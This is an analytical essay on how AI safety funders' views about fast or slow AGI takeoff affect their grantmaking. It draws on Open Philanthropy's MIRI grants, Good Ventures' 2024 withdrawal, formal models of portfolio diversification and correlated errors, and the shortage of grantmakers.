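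A funder that hedges across arrival dates for AGI may still be unprepared for a fast takeoff. Suppose it funds four teams, which plan for AGI in 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2045. The teams would disagree about almost everything to do with hiring and saving. But if they all counted on three years of visible progress after AGI, all four plans would fail if takeoff took six weeks. Coefficient Giving may well have considered this privately, but its public statements don't show whether it has.

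### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Open Philanthropy's early decisions about MIRI are a good test of whether a funder's view of takeoff decides its grants. MIRI's leading thinkers expected a much more sudden takeoff than Davidson did, and Open Philanthropy explained those decisions in unusual detail.

For the 2016 review, MIRI chose five recent results. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers examined each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics also reviewed papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not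 it had made real progress.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

Takeoff speed doesn't appear among the published reasons for holding back. MIRI's unusual pessimism counted in its favour, because Open Philanthropy's staff thought some people in the field should study how standard safety methods could fail, and that MIRI might be especially good at it. Paul Christiano, best known in this debate for arguing that takeoff will probably be slow, tended to be the most optimistic of the technical advisers about MIRI's work. He would have been an unlikely supporter if the advisers had been judging MIRI mainly by its view of takeoff.

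Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI was much larger. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a big one would look like a special endorsement. Its staff remained sceptical on balance, but they funded the research because it was so different from everyone else's and had some chance of being extremely valuable.

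Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). In 2020 MIRI received about $7.7 million for another two years, part of it from a different donor. The grants grew from $500,000 a year to almost $4 million a year, and the largest came in the same year as Cotra's report. Open Philanthropy made these grants even though its own researchers mostly didn't share MIRI's view of takeoff.

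But by the end of 2024, MIRI was on Todd's list of organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He also thought that most work on agent foundations, the theoretical research MIRI was known for, fell below Open Philanthropy's bar for a grant. Good Ventures hasn't published a reason specific to MIRI, but several are plausible. Since 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff had had doubts about MIRI's research and had complained that its undiplomatic communication put off mainstream AI researchers. MIRI also moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication in early 2024.

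A belief in slow takeoff might have contributed to the end of the funding, because someone who expects many chances to learn from mistakes has less use for a theory that has to be right the first time. But there is no direct evidence of this, and the earlier growth in the grants counts against it.

### Why Good Ventures withdrew from some fields

MIRI's case was part of a wider withdrawal that Good Ventures announced in 2024. The fields it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It said that engaging with so many fields took too much of its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they found more convincing. It added that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

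In the public discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz gave reasons for the cuts that had nothing to do with takeoff. He said that each field used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and added to his stress. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a name for this. He also objected to what he saw as the rationalist community's habit of making room for fringe opinions. He had made broad cuts because he didn't have time to judge every group himself and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it.

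Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought reputation explained most of the withdrawal. He also suspected that Open Philanthropy's estimates would become less reliable wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions, because the staff needed to avoid repeated conflict with their main funder. If he is right, a funder's opinions can influence Open Philanthropy's research as well as its grants. He offered this as a guess about incentives, and he had a stake in the dispute because LessWrong lost funding in the withdrawal.

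One can also ask which cuts each explanation would predict. The categories below are Todd's, and the predictions are rough.

| Work that Good Ventures stopped funding | If it expected a fast takeoff soon | If it expected a slow takeoff | If it worried about politics, reputation or its leaders' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Keep, since either party may have to act quickly | Keep | Cut |
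| Digital sentience and regulation of explosive growth | Keep, since there may be no time later | Could wait | Cut, at least for digital sentience |
| The rationality community, including MIRI | Unclear | Unclear | Cut |
| High school outreach | Cut, since students need years to become useful | Keep | Possibly cut |

Neither view of takeoff would lead a funder to drop everything on the list. A funder who expected a fast takeoff soon would drop high school outreach but would want to keep several of the other items. One who expected a slow takeoff might postpone work on digital sentience, but would have little reason to stop funding high school outreach or Republican think tanks. Politics, reputation and limited attention explain the list better, but they could explain almost any list, so the fit is only moderately strong evidence that they were the reasons.

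In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again. It also agreed to consider, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy work and some futurism research. Shorter timelines could help explain the change, since they would make questions about digital minds more urgent, but its leaders may also have found more time or become less worried about reputation.

In a 2024 post and his replies to critics, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy. His team recommended such work to other donors, and he thought there was a shortage of strong projects, not of money. Habryka replied that outside donors refused most of these recommendations and that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied the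 95% figure, particularly for his own team, but agreed that other funders declined most recommendations. A conservative group might therefore still have found money, but it had to persuade donors who usually refused.

### How to tell a takeoff view from other causes

Grant totals can't separate these explanations, because a funder may refuse a proposal for many reasons at once, but more detailed records could. When Good Ventures doesn't want to fund a grant, Coefficient Giving often recommends it to another donor. In those cases, the Coefficient Giving staff's own view of takeoff evidently wasn't the obstacle. A list of such cases, even without names, would help to separate Good Ventures' preferences from the staff's judgement.

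Grantmakers could also score each proposal twice, once assuming a fast takeoff and once assuming a slow one. Suppose proposal A would be worth 8 points in a slow takeoff and 2 in a fast one, while proposal B would be worth 4 and 5. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, their expected values are:

A = 8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p

B = 4(1 − p) + 5p = 4 + p

The two are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57%. A funder who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 25% prefers A, by 6.5 points to 4.25. One who puts it at 70% prefers B, by 4.7 to 3.8. But two funders at 10% and 50% would both choose A, despite their large disagreement. If most real proposals ranked the same way across the range of staff opinion on takeoff, those opinions would have little effect on which grants were chosen. They could still affect which proposals were submitted.

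If grantmakers recorded their probabilities every year, an outsider could also see whether a change of mind came before a change in grants. Without such records, it is hard to tell how shorter timelines have affected Coefficient Giving's grants since 2024, because over the same period it hired more grantmakers, greatly increased its budget and began preparing for new donors. Its late increase in technical safety grants looks like a response to faster AI progress, but it also followed a period when Coefficient Giving had struggled to hire people who could assess such grants.

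## When a shared error is costly, and when more funders reduce it

Even if one funder's view of takeoff affects much of the field, adding funders won't necessarily help. The argument for adding them depends on four premises, any of which could be false. Preparing mostly for the wrong kind of takeoff has to be harmful. The new funders have to be reasonably well informed and make different mistakes from the dominant funder, and their money has to change what the field as a whole does.

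### Whether a lopsided portfolio is worse on average

People usually diversify to reduce risk. An investor buys shares in many companies because losing everything would hurt more than doubling the money would help. A donor who cares only about the expected amount of good doesn't have this reason to diversify. Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and every dollar spent preparing for the takeoff that happens does the same amount of good. If the field spends 90% of its money on fast takeoff, there is an even chance that either 90% or 10% of its money will have gone to the takeoff that happens. The average is 50%, which an even split would achieve with certainty.

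Tomasik (2013) argues that donors to large charities that can easily expand should be roughly neutral about risk and shouldn't diversify. He recommends the opposite for small, new charities, because returns diminish at a small scale and donors learn by backing several projects.

Returns probably diminish in AI safety too. The first few million dollars for a neglected problem go to the best people and the most obvious projects, and later money goes to weaker ones. If the field already has twenty teams writing emergency plans and nobody drafting legislation, the next team will probably do more good on legislation, even if a fast takeoff is somewhat more likely than a slow one. A lopsided portfolio therefore does less good on average than a more balanced one, so even a donor who is indifferent to risk should object to it.

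Diminishing returns matter even to a donor whose own grants are too small to cause them, if other donors make the same bets. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* makes this point about investments. When markets fall, most donors lose money at once, so what matters is how quickly returns diminish across all giving to a cause, whether it comes from a million donors or one. Beliefs about takeoff can coincide too. If a thousand small donors all expect a fast takeoff, their combined portfolio is as lopsided as that of one large funder who expects the same.

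*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* considers donors who don't simply maximise expected good, because they avoid risk for its own sake or dislike gambles with unknown odds. Nobody knows the odds of a fast takeoff, so these donors may have an extra reason to spread their money. The argument doesn't depend on that reason, since diminishing returns are enough to support it.

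### What a wrong split costs

An illustrative model shows how large the cost might be. Let p be the probability of fast takeoff that someone would give after weighing all the available evidence well, and let q be the share of the field's money spent on fast takeoff. Assume that each doubling of the money spent on the takeoff that happens adds the same amount of good. Returns are then logarithmic, and the expected good is:

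p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is greatest when q equals p, so a funder who gives fast takeoff a 70% chance will split its money 70/30. If the funder's probability is q when the well-informed probability is p, the loss is:

L = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. With logarithmic returns, a loss of L does as much harm as cutting the whole budget by a fraction 1 − e^(−L).

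In the table below, the well-informed probabilities are 50/50.

| Who funds the field | Fast/slow split | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder at 90% fast | 90/10 | 0.51 | 40% |
| One funder at 85% fast | 85/15 | 0.34 | 29% |
| One funder at 30% fast | 30/70 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Two equal funders at 90% and 30% | 60/40 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Two equal funders at 90% and 85% | 87.5/12.5 | 0.41 | 34% |

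Adding the funder at 30% removes nearly all of the loss, because its error is in the opposite direction. The funder at 85% is closer to the right answer than the first funder, but adding it helps much less, because both lean heavily in the same direction.

The loss from the joint split is never greater than the funders' average loss, which is the average of what the field would lose if each funder controlled all the money. For the funders at 90% and 30%, the average loss is 0.30 and the joint loss is 0.02. For those at 90% and 85%, the average loss is 0.42 and the joint loss is 0.41. This is because L is convex in q, so the loss at a point between two splits lies below the straight line joining their losses. The result holds for any value of p and any number of funders, as long as the average is weighted by each funder's money.

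But the joint split can do worse than the best funder alone. The funder at 85% would lose only 0.34 if it controlled all the funding. If people knew in advance which funder had the best judgement, they should let that funder decide. When nobody knows, the joint split should be compared with the funders' average loss.

This calculation assumes logarithmic returns, which may diminish too fast. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* doubted, on both theoretical and empirical grounds, that philanthropic returns diminish faster than logarithmically. If the good done is instead proportional to the square root of the money, returns diminish more slowly, and a 90/10 split costs the equivalent of 20% of the budget rather than 40%. But a funder 90% confident in fast takeoff would then put almost 99% of its money there, which costs 39%. The slower rate therefore makes little difference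 in this case. The loss disappears only as returns come close to proportional.

The share of the portfolio that is useful in both kinds of takeoff matters much more. Suppose half the budget pays for such work, and the funder splits only the other half 90/10 in favor of fast takeoff. Then 95% of the money was useful if takeoff is fast and 55% if it is slow, compared with 75% in either case under an even split. With logarithmic returns, the 90/10 split costs about 4% of the budget. A great deal of safety research is useful either way, so the cost of a shared error could be nearer 4% than 40%. It would be higher if each kind of takeoff requires something that general research can't replace. For example, research on understanding AI models won't give officials an emergency plan they can carry out in a week.

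### When funders make the same mistake

A funder's error is the probability it assigns to fast takeoff minus the well-informed probability. We assume that errors average zero, that every funder's error has the same variance σ², and that any two funders' errors have the same correlation ρ. When ρ is 0, knowing one funder's error doesn't help predict another's, and when ρ is 1, all funders make the same error.

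The error in the field's joint split is the average of the funders' errors, weighted by their shares of the money. Its variance is:

σ²(H + ρ(1 − H)) = σ²((1 − ρ)H + ρ)

Here H is the Herfindahl index of those shares. If n equal funders were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of funders:

n = 1/((1 − ρ)H + ρ)

Comparing variances is reasonable because, for small errors, the loss in the model is roughly proportional to the squared error. The last two rows of this table use the concentration indices calculated earlier for AI safety philanthropy, 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for the 2026 forecasts.

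| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal funders | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| A hundred equal funders | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| AI safety, 2025 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AI safety, 2026 forecast | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If funders' errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of funders never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred funders are equivalent to about two independent ones. Correlation also shrinks the apparent improvement between 2025 and 2026. The effective number rises from 1.8 to 3.0 if errors are independent, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5.

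Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety funders, and doing so would require a record of their probabilities. ρ is very probably well above zero, since the funders read the same forecasts and recruit from the same circles. The formula also assumes the same correlation between every pair, which can't be quite right, because two funders who take the same advice must be more correlated than two who don't.

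A small funder with different errors can therefore be worth more than a large one with similar errors. Suppose one institution controls all the money. If a second funder takes over 30% of it, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the variance of the field's error falls by 8%. If their errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls by 18% even if the second funder takes over only 10% of the money.

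### When the large funder moves its money

So far, each funder has split its own money and ignored the others. A large funder might instead have a target for the whole field. Suppose it wants 90% of all the money to go to fast takeoff and 10% to slow takeoff, and a small donor puts 5% of the field's money into slow takeoff. The large funder then adds only the other 5% and puts the rest of its money into fast takeoff, so the field stays at 90/10. This is called crowding out, and in effect the small donor has paid for more work on fast takeoff.

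The large funder can't fully offset a bigger donor. If the donor puts 20% of the field's money into slow takeoff, the large funder can withdraw all its own money from that area, but the field still ends up at 80/20. When the two takeoffs are equally likely, the donor's money reduces the cost of the wrong split from 40% of the budget to 20%. If the large funder had ignored the donor and split its own money 90/10, the field would have reached 72/28 and the cost would have been 10%.

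If both funders react to each other, their budgets can matter more than their exact beliefs. In the earlier example of two equal funders at 90% and 30%, the first thinks the field spends too little on fast takeoff and puts all its money there, while the second thinks the opposite and puts everything into slow takeoff. The field ends up at 50/50 only because their budgets are equal. If the first had four fifths of the money, the split would be 80/20, even if the second were much better informed.

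A real funder would behave like this only if it had a target for the whole field, not just for its own grants, and knew what others were funding early enough to respond. It would also have to regard their projects as good substitutes for its own and already have money in the area. After Good Ventures stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, it had no grants to them left to withdraw in response to other donors' giving.

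Crowding out seems more likely at the level of a single organisation. A grantmaker who learns that a group has already raised most of its budget may give it less, without thinking about takeoff. But if a grantee has capped Good Ventures' share of its budget, a gift from another donor lets it accept more from Good Ventures. A small donor who wants to change the field's balance should therefore look for organisations that have reached such a cap, or for work that the large funder has ruled out.

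### Juries that share their evidence

The classic mathematical argument for asking many people instead of one is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains it for a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally competent, and their votes are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 84% in a group of five. But if two of the three voters always copy the third, the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as one voter alone.

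Voters can make the same error without copying each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have heard the same witnesses or learned the same methods. When one of them is right, the evidence probably wasn't misleading, so the others are more likely to be right too. Similarly, two funders who have never spoken could make the same error about takeoff because both relied on Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's data.

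Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) consider it unrealistic to assume that voters judge independently, so they replace Condorcet's theorem with one in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. Voters in their version tend to be competent but can be misled by the evidence they share. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the available evidence about takeoff has a 30% chance of being misleading and otherwise points the right way, even an enormous group of funders who relied on it would be wrong about 30% of the time. Adding funders would not lower that rate unless they brought different evidence.

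The pattern of correlation matters as well as its size. Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation can make a jury less reliable, and that enlarging a correlated jury can make it worse until it reaches a certain size. But Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, found that with a suitable voting rule, a large group can converge on the right answer despite significant correlation, if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows.

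Pivato's condition can be met even when people within small circles agree closely, as long as the circles are independent of one another. For example, a hundred equal funders might form twenty circles of five, with errors correlated at 0.8 within each circle and uncorrelated between circles. By the same variance calculation as before, they would be equivalent to about 24 independent funders. If the errors of all hundred were correlated at 0.8 with one another, they would be equivalent to 1.2. Five new funders from one social circle therefore add much less than five from separate circles.

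The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each member of a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. This is a reasonable approximation of a field in which one funder funds most of the researchers and smaller donors often adopt its conclusions. Suppose there are five equal funders, and each of the other four copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges independently. The correlation is then 0.5 between the leader and each follower, and 0.25 between any two followers. Together the five are equivalent to about 2.1 independent funders.

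Unlike copying, discussion gives each funder more evidence, though it also makes their errors more similar. For five equal funders, an increase in the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth accepting if the discussion also reduces each funder's typical error by more than about 23%. Keeping funders apart would therefore be a mistake if they had a lot to learn from each other.

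Funders also differ from jurors in that they don't have to reach a single verdict, so a minority can still spend its own money. If seven of an institution's ten grantmakers expect a slow takeoff and the institution sets its strategy by majority vote, it may make no preparations for a fast one. If each grantmaker controls a tenth of the budget, the other three can spend their share preparing for a fast takeoff. So a single institution can keep some diversity by letting its staff make grants that their colleagues wouldn't have chosen.

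### How scientists divide their work

Philosophers of science have studied how many people should work on each approach while nobody knows which will succeed. This is closer to a funder's problem than finding the right answer, which is the subject of jury theorems.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so everyone uses it, and they never find the structure because only guesswork would have worked. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some of them had built models.

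In Kitcher's first version of the model, n chemists using a method have a probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success. Here p is the method's chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. He assumed that the two methods couldn't both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

The community should divide its work whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Suppose there are a hundred chemists, k is 0.1, and the two methods have chances of 60% and 30%. The best division puts about 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the other, which gives the community an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses the better method. With only six chemists, everyone should use the better method. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one scenario, and the case for dividing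 the work becomes stronger as its budget grows.

Kitcher's second version has an exception that also applies to the takeoff model. Some methods achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. If one method needs the whole community or more to reach its potential, everyone should work on the more promising method. The argument from convexity fails in such cases because returns increase at first. If an emergency response system costs 60% of the field's budget and is useless when half built, and preparing for slow takeoff has a similar minimum cost, an even split will achieve nothing whether takeoff is fast or slow. Two funders who split the budget this way could do worse than one who spends it all on a single kind of preparation.

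The need for a critical mass also makes it hard for a lone dissenter to help, since one chemist who switches to the neglected method may not be enough to get it started. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can bring a whole group along. Similarly, a funder big enough to pay for a complete team can open up a neglected area that a hundred uncoordinated small donors can't.

He also found that selfish scientists might divide their work better than those who care only about the truth. If each wants to win a prize, a crowded method becomes unattractive because it has more competitors. In the example with a hundred chemists, about 67 would use the better method and 33 the other, and the community's chance of success would be less than one percentage point below the best possible. Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), where he explains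 the custom of giving all credit to the first discoverer as a way of allocating resources among research programmes to society's benefit.

These results may be fragile. Kitcher acknowledged that the scientists in his model need to know the methods' chances of success. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models leads to qualitatively different behaviour. Philanthropy also has no obvious equivalent of the prize. A funder who prepares for a takeoff that nobody else expects may get no credit if it doesn't happen, and if it happens and goes badly, nobody may survive to give credit. AI safety funders therefore can't count on self-interest to lead them to prepare for different scenarios.

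In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) studied how a community can avoid settling on one theory too early. He drew on the history of stomach ulcer research, in which an influential 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. They largely ignored bacteria as a cause of ulcers until the 1980s. In Zollman's model, scientists keep working on different theories if they see only some of one another's results, or if they start with extreme beliefs. If both conditions hold, they never agree, even after the evidence should have settled the question.

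The scientists in Zollman's model benefit from diversity because they can test several theories and later adopt the best one. Funders can learn about takeoff similarly while AI systems are improving gradually, for example by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. But once a fast takeoff begins, they may not have time to move their money. Diversity among funders is then useful mainly as insurance, because preparations for a fast takeoff have to be in place before it starts.

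A single funder can provide some of this insurance itself. *Centralized funding and epistemic exploration* (2017) describes a simulation in which one central body funds all research. When the range of possible projects was large, choosing some of them at random produced significantly better results than peer review. A dominant AI safety funder could set aside part of its budget for a lottery among competent proposals, including some that assume a takeoff it considers unlikely. But its staff would still decide which proposals were competent, so an error about takeoff could affect the lottery too.

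### When another funder makes things worse

Diversity among funders isn't valuable in itself. In the earlier example, the funder at 30% helped because the well-informed probabilities were 50/50. Suppose instead that the evidence supports a 90% chance of fast takeoff. With a lone funder at 90%, the field loses nothing. If half the money goes to a funder at 30%, the joint split is again 60/40, but the field loses 0.23, the equivalent of 20% of its budget. Adding the second funder helps only if the well-informed probability of fast takeoff is below about 77%. Nobody knows the well-informed probability, so the case for adding this funder depends partly on how confident the field should be in the first one's judgement.

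A funder's views can also be independent but bad. In the variance model, a second funder with half the money and unrelated errors reduces the field's error only if its typical error is less than about 1.7 times the first funder's. If it has a tenth of the money, its typical error can be up to 4.4 times as large, because its errors affect less of the spending. If it has half the money but its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first funder's, the limit is only about 1.1 times.

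The jury theorems have the same limitation. Adding voters who are less competent than the existing ones gives errors more chance to cancel but lowers the average quality of the votes, and either effect can be stronger. It is often hard to tell which voters are less competent, especially about takeoff, which has never happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two are some evidence of judgement, but a person could be good at those and still be wrong about what happens after AI automates AI research.

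Some new funders may have no considered view of takeoff, but they still bet on one through the grants they choose. A foundation that funds ten-year training programmes out of habit is acting as though it expects a slow or late takeoff. Its errors may be mostly independent of Coefficient Giving's, but its money will help balance the field only if the field has too little work of that kind.

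## The case for keeping funding in few hands

The calculations so far leave out the drawbacks of adding funders. A large funder needs experienced staff, who are scarce, and several funders acting separately may back a harmful project that one careful funder would have refused. A single institution can also diversify its own funding, as Open Philanthropy has tried to do across causes since 2016.

### Separate budgets inside one funder

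Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy didn't put all its money into the cause its staff thought best. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. For instance, someone who thinks a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a person will probably find campaigns against battery cages far more valuable than malaria nets, but someone who thinks chickens don't matter will think the campaigns do no good. More evidence may never settle their disagreement.

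Karnofsky's main argument for spreading money across worldviews was diminishing returns, not risk aversion. He guessed that in areas such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $10 million and ten worldviews to choose from. The first million spent on the best worldview does 5 units of good, and the first million spent on any of the others does 1. Spending everything on the best does 10 units of good, while spending a million on each does 14. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted this limit and applied his argument only to worldviews of broadly similar expected value.

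His second argument was about fairness. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares it to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split any winnings. If people with different values didn't know which of them would end up rich, they might agree that the rich one should spend something on everyone's favourite cause. This argument has less force for takeoff, because people who disagree about takeoff mostly disagree about facts. But diminishing returns apply to takeoff just as much as to causes.

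In 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own worldview and standard for a good grant. One would judge grants by their effect on the long-term future, another by how much they helped people living now, and a third would count animals as well. The long-term buckets would together get at least half the money. Good Ventures' funders would ultimately decide the split.

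None of these buckets was for a particular kind of takeoff. AI safety belonged with the long-term future, so a grantmaker who expected a takeoff of six weeks and one who expected ten years would have drawn on the same money. Coefficient Giving has not published a division of its AI budget by takeoff speed since then. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes a looser kind of hedging in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He writes that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that looks good across many futures. That should make an error about takeoff much less harmful, provided the futures the staff consider include both fast and slow takeoffs.

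A takeoff bucket would be easy to design. In the earlier example, two equal funders at 90% and 30% together split the field's money 60/40. One institution could get the same split by giving half its budget to each of two teams with those views, as long as each team controlled its own money. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan was for interested staff to enter their own estimates of important quantities, discuss their disagreements and publish the medians. A budget based on the median could leave out the minority entirely, as a majority vote could.

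A single institution can also arrange loans between teams preparing for different takeoff speeds. Preparations for a fast takeoff have to be ready before it begins, while much of the work for a slow one can wait. A slow-takeoff team could therefore lend part of its budget to a fast-takeoff team today and get the money back if takeoff turns out to be slow. Open Philanthropy was considering deals roughly like this in 2018, when it wrote about moving capital to whichever funding bucket could use it especially well. Two foundations with different owners, lawyers and boards would probably never agree on such a loan.

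### The AI worldviews contest

A single funder can also pay outsiders to challenge it. In its plans for 2019, Open Philanthropy made a major priority of documenting its own debatable views and inviting more argument about them. Schukraft and Favaloro's *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) offered prize money for essays on either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely it was that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. Neither question was about how long takeoff would last.

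Open Philanthropy (2023) offered six essay prizes totaling $225,000. A panel of its own employees judged the entries, basing two thirds of the score on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that nobody would write for one person's opinions, but it published the range of their estimates: about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. People inside the institution already disagreed a good deal, which helps the case for a single funder.

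Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winners from 135 entries. Most of the winners argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than people in AI safety tend to think. One first prize went to three writers who argued that financial markets weren't expecting AGI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other with the essay most relevant to takeoff. He argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden jump in AI abilities after which existing safety methods would stop working. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and specialists estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its AI worldview.

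Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to pay its critics, but the announcement didn't report that any judge had changed an estimate or that any grant had changed as a result. Schukraft warned that the judges disagreed with some of the winning arguments, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The winners received prizes rather than budgets, so their essays could redirect money only by persuading the staff. A separate funder can spend its own money without persuading them, which is crucial for hedging against a mistake the staff can't see.

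### Colleagues or separate institutions

Jack Lewars, the donor adviser, thinks several capable people will hedge better in different organisations than in the same team or office. He offers no comparison as evidence, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a fund. Still, colleagues read the same memos, answer to the same managers and work for the same owner. A team with an unusual view of takeoff keeps its budget only as long as the organisation's leaders allow it. When Good Ventures withdrew from several fields in 2024, it overrode the staff, whereas a second institution's grants would have continued.

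Some of the record counts against Lewars. Open Philanthropy's rules let programme officers make grants that senior staff doubted, and it funded MIRI for years even though MIRI's researchers held a different view of takeoff. Some internal hedging evidently worked, though it may have become harder since. In his letter, Berger regrets the departure in 2025 of Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of the longest-serving staff working on AI strategy. Davidson and Cotra were two of the people best able to question the institution's assumptions about takeoff from the inside. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving increasingly needs people who can turn that sort of research into a plan for grants, and he mentions rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

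When Coefficient Giving changed its name in 2025, it described a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several major donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has also converted some internal programmes into funds that other donors can join. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Having more donors makes one family's preferences matter less, because staff can take a grant that Good Ventures has refused to someone else, but it offers much less protection against an error that the staff share.

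### The shortage of grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing the equivalent of full-time work investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He thought the number might be 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs.

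That August, Manifund published a count, based partly on guesses, of the full-time staff working on AI safety at each funder. It lists 70 at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview, 8 each at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic, and no more than 2 at any other funder. Coefficient Giving has nearly two thirds of the total of 109. That total probably includes many people who don't investigate grants, so it fits Hazell's wider definition better than his narrower one.

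The usual evidence that staff are the limiting factor comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. It gave about $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, and had only three grant investigators in late November 2025. Berger's letter puts the final figures at $46 million and $157 million, with more than 200 grants in 2025, or about $52 million and at least 67 grants per investigator. The team had tripled in size during the year, and it estimated that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, there were plenty of good projects in 2024 but too few people to find them.

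Besides hiring, Berger credits a detailed call for proposals and a simpler approval process in 2025, and he says better AI models had made experimental safety research more practical. Three new hires in 2023 might therefore have found much less to fund. On a wider measure, Coefficient Giving says its commitments to technical safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. It still gave staff time as the main limit on its work.

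All this means that a second large funder would take up grantmakers' time, which money can't easily replace. If it hires fifteen experienced grantmakers from existing funders, the field gains no grantmakers, and proposals will wait longer while some of them spend a year setting up an office. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often fills fewer posts than it planned to, and it extended the deadline for its May 2026 recruitment because too few people had applied.

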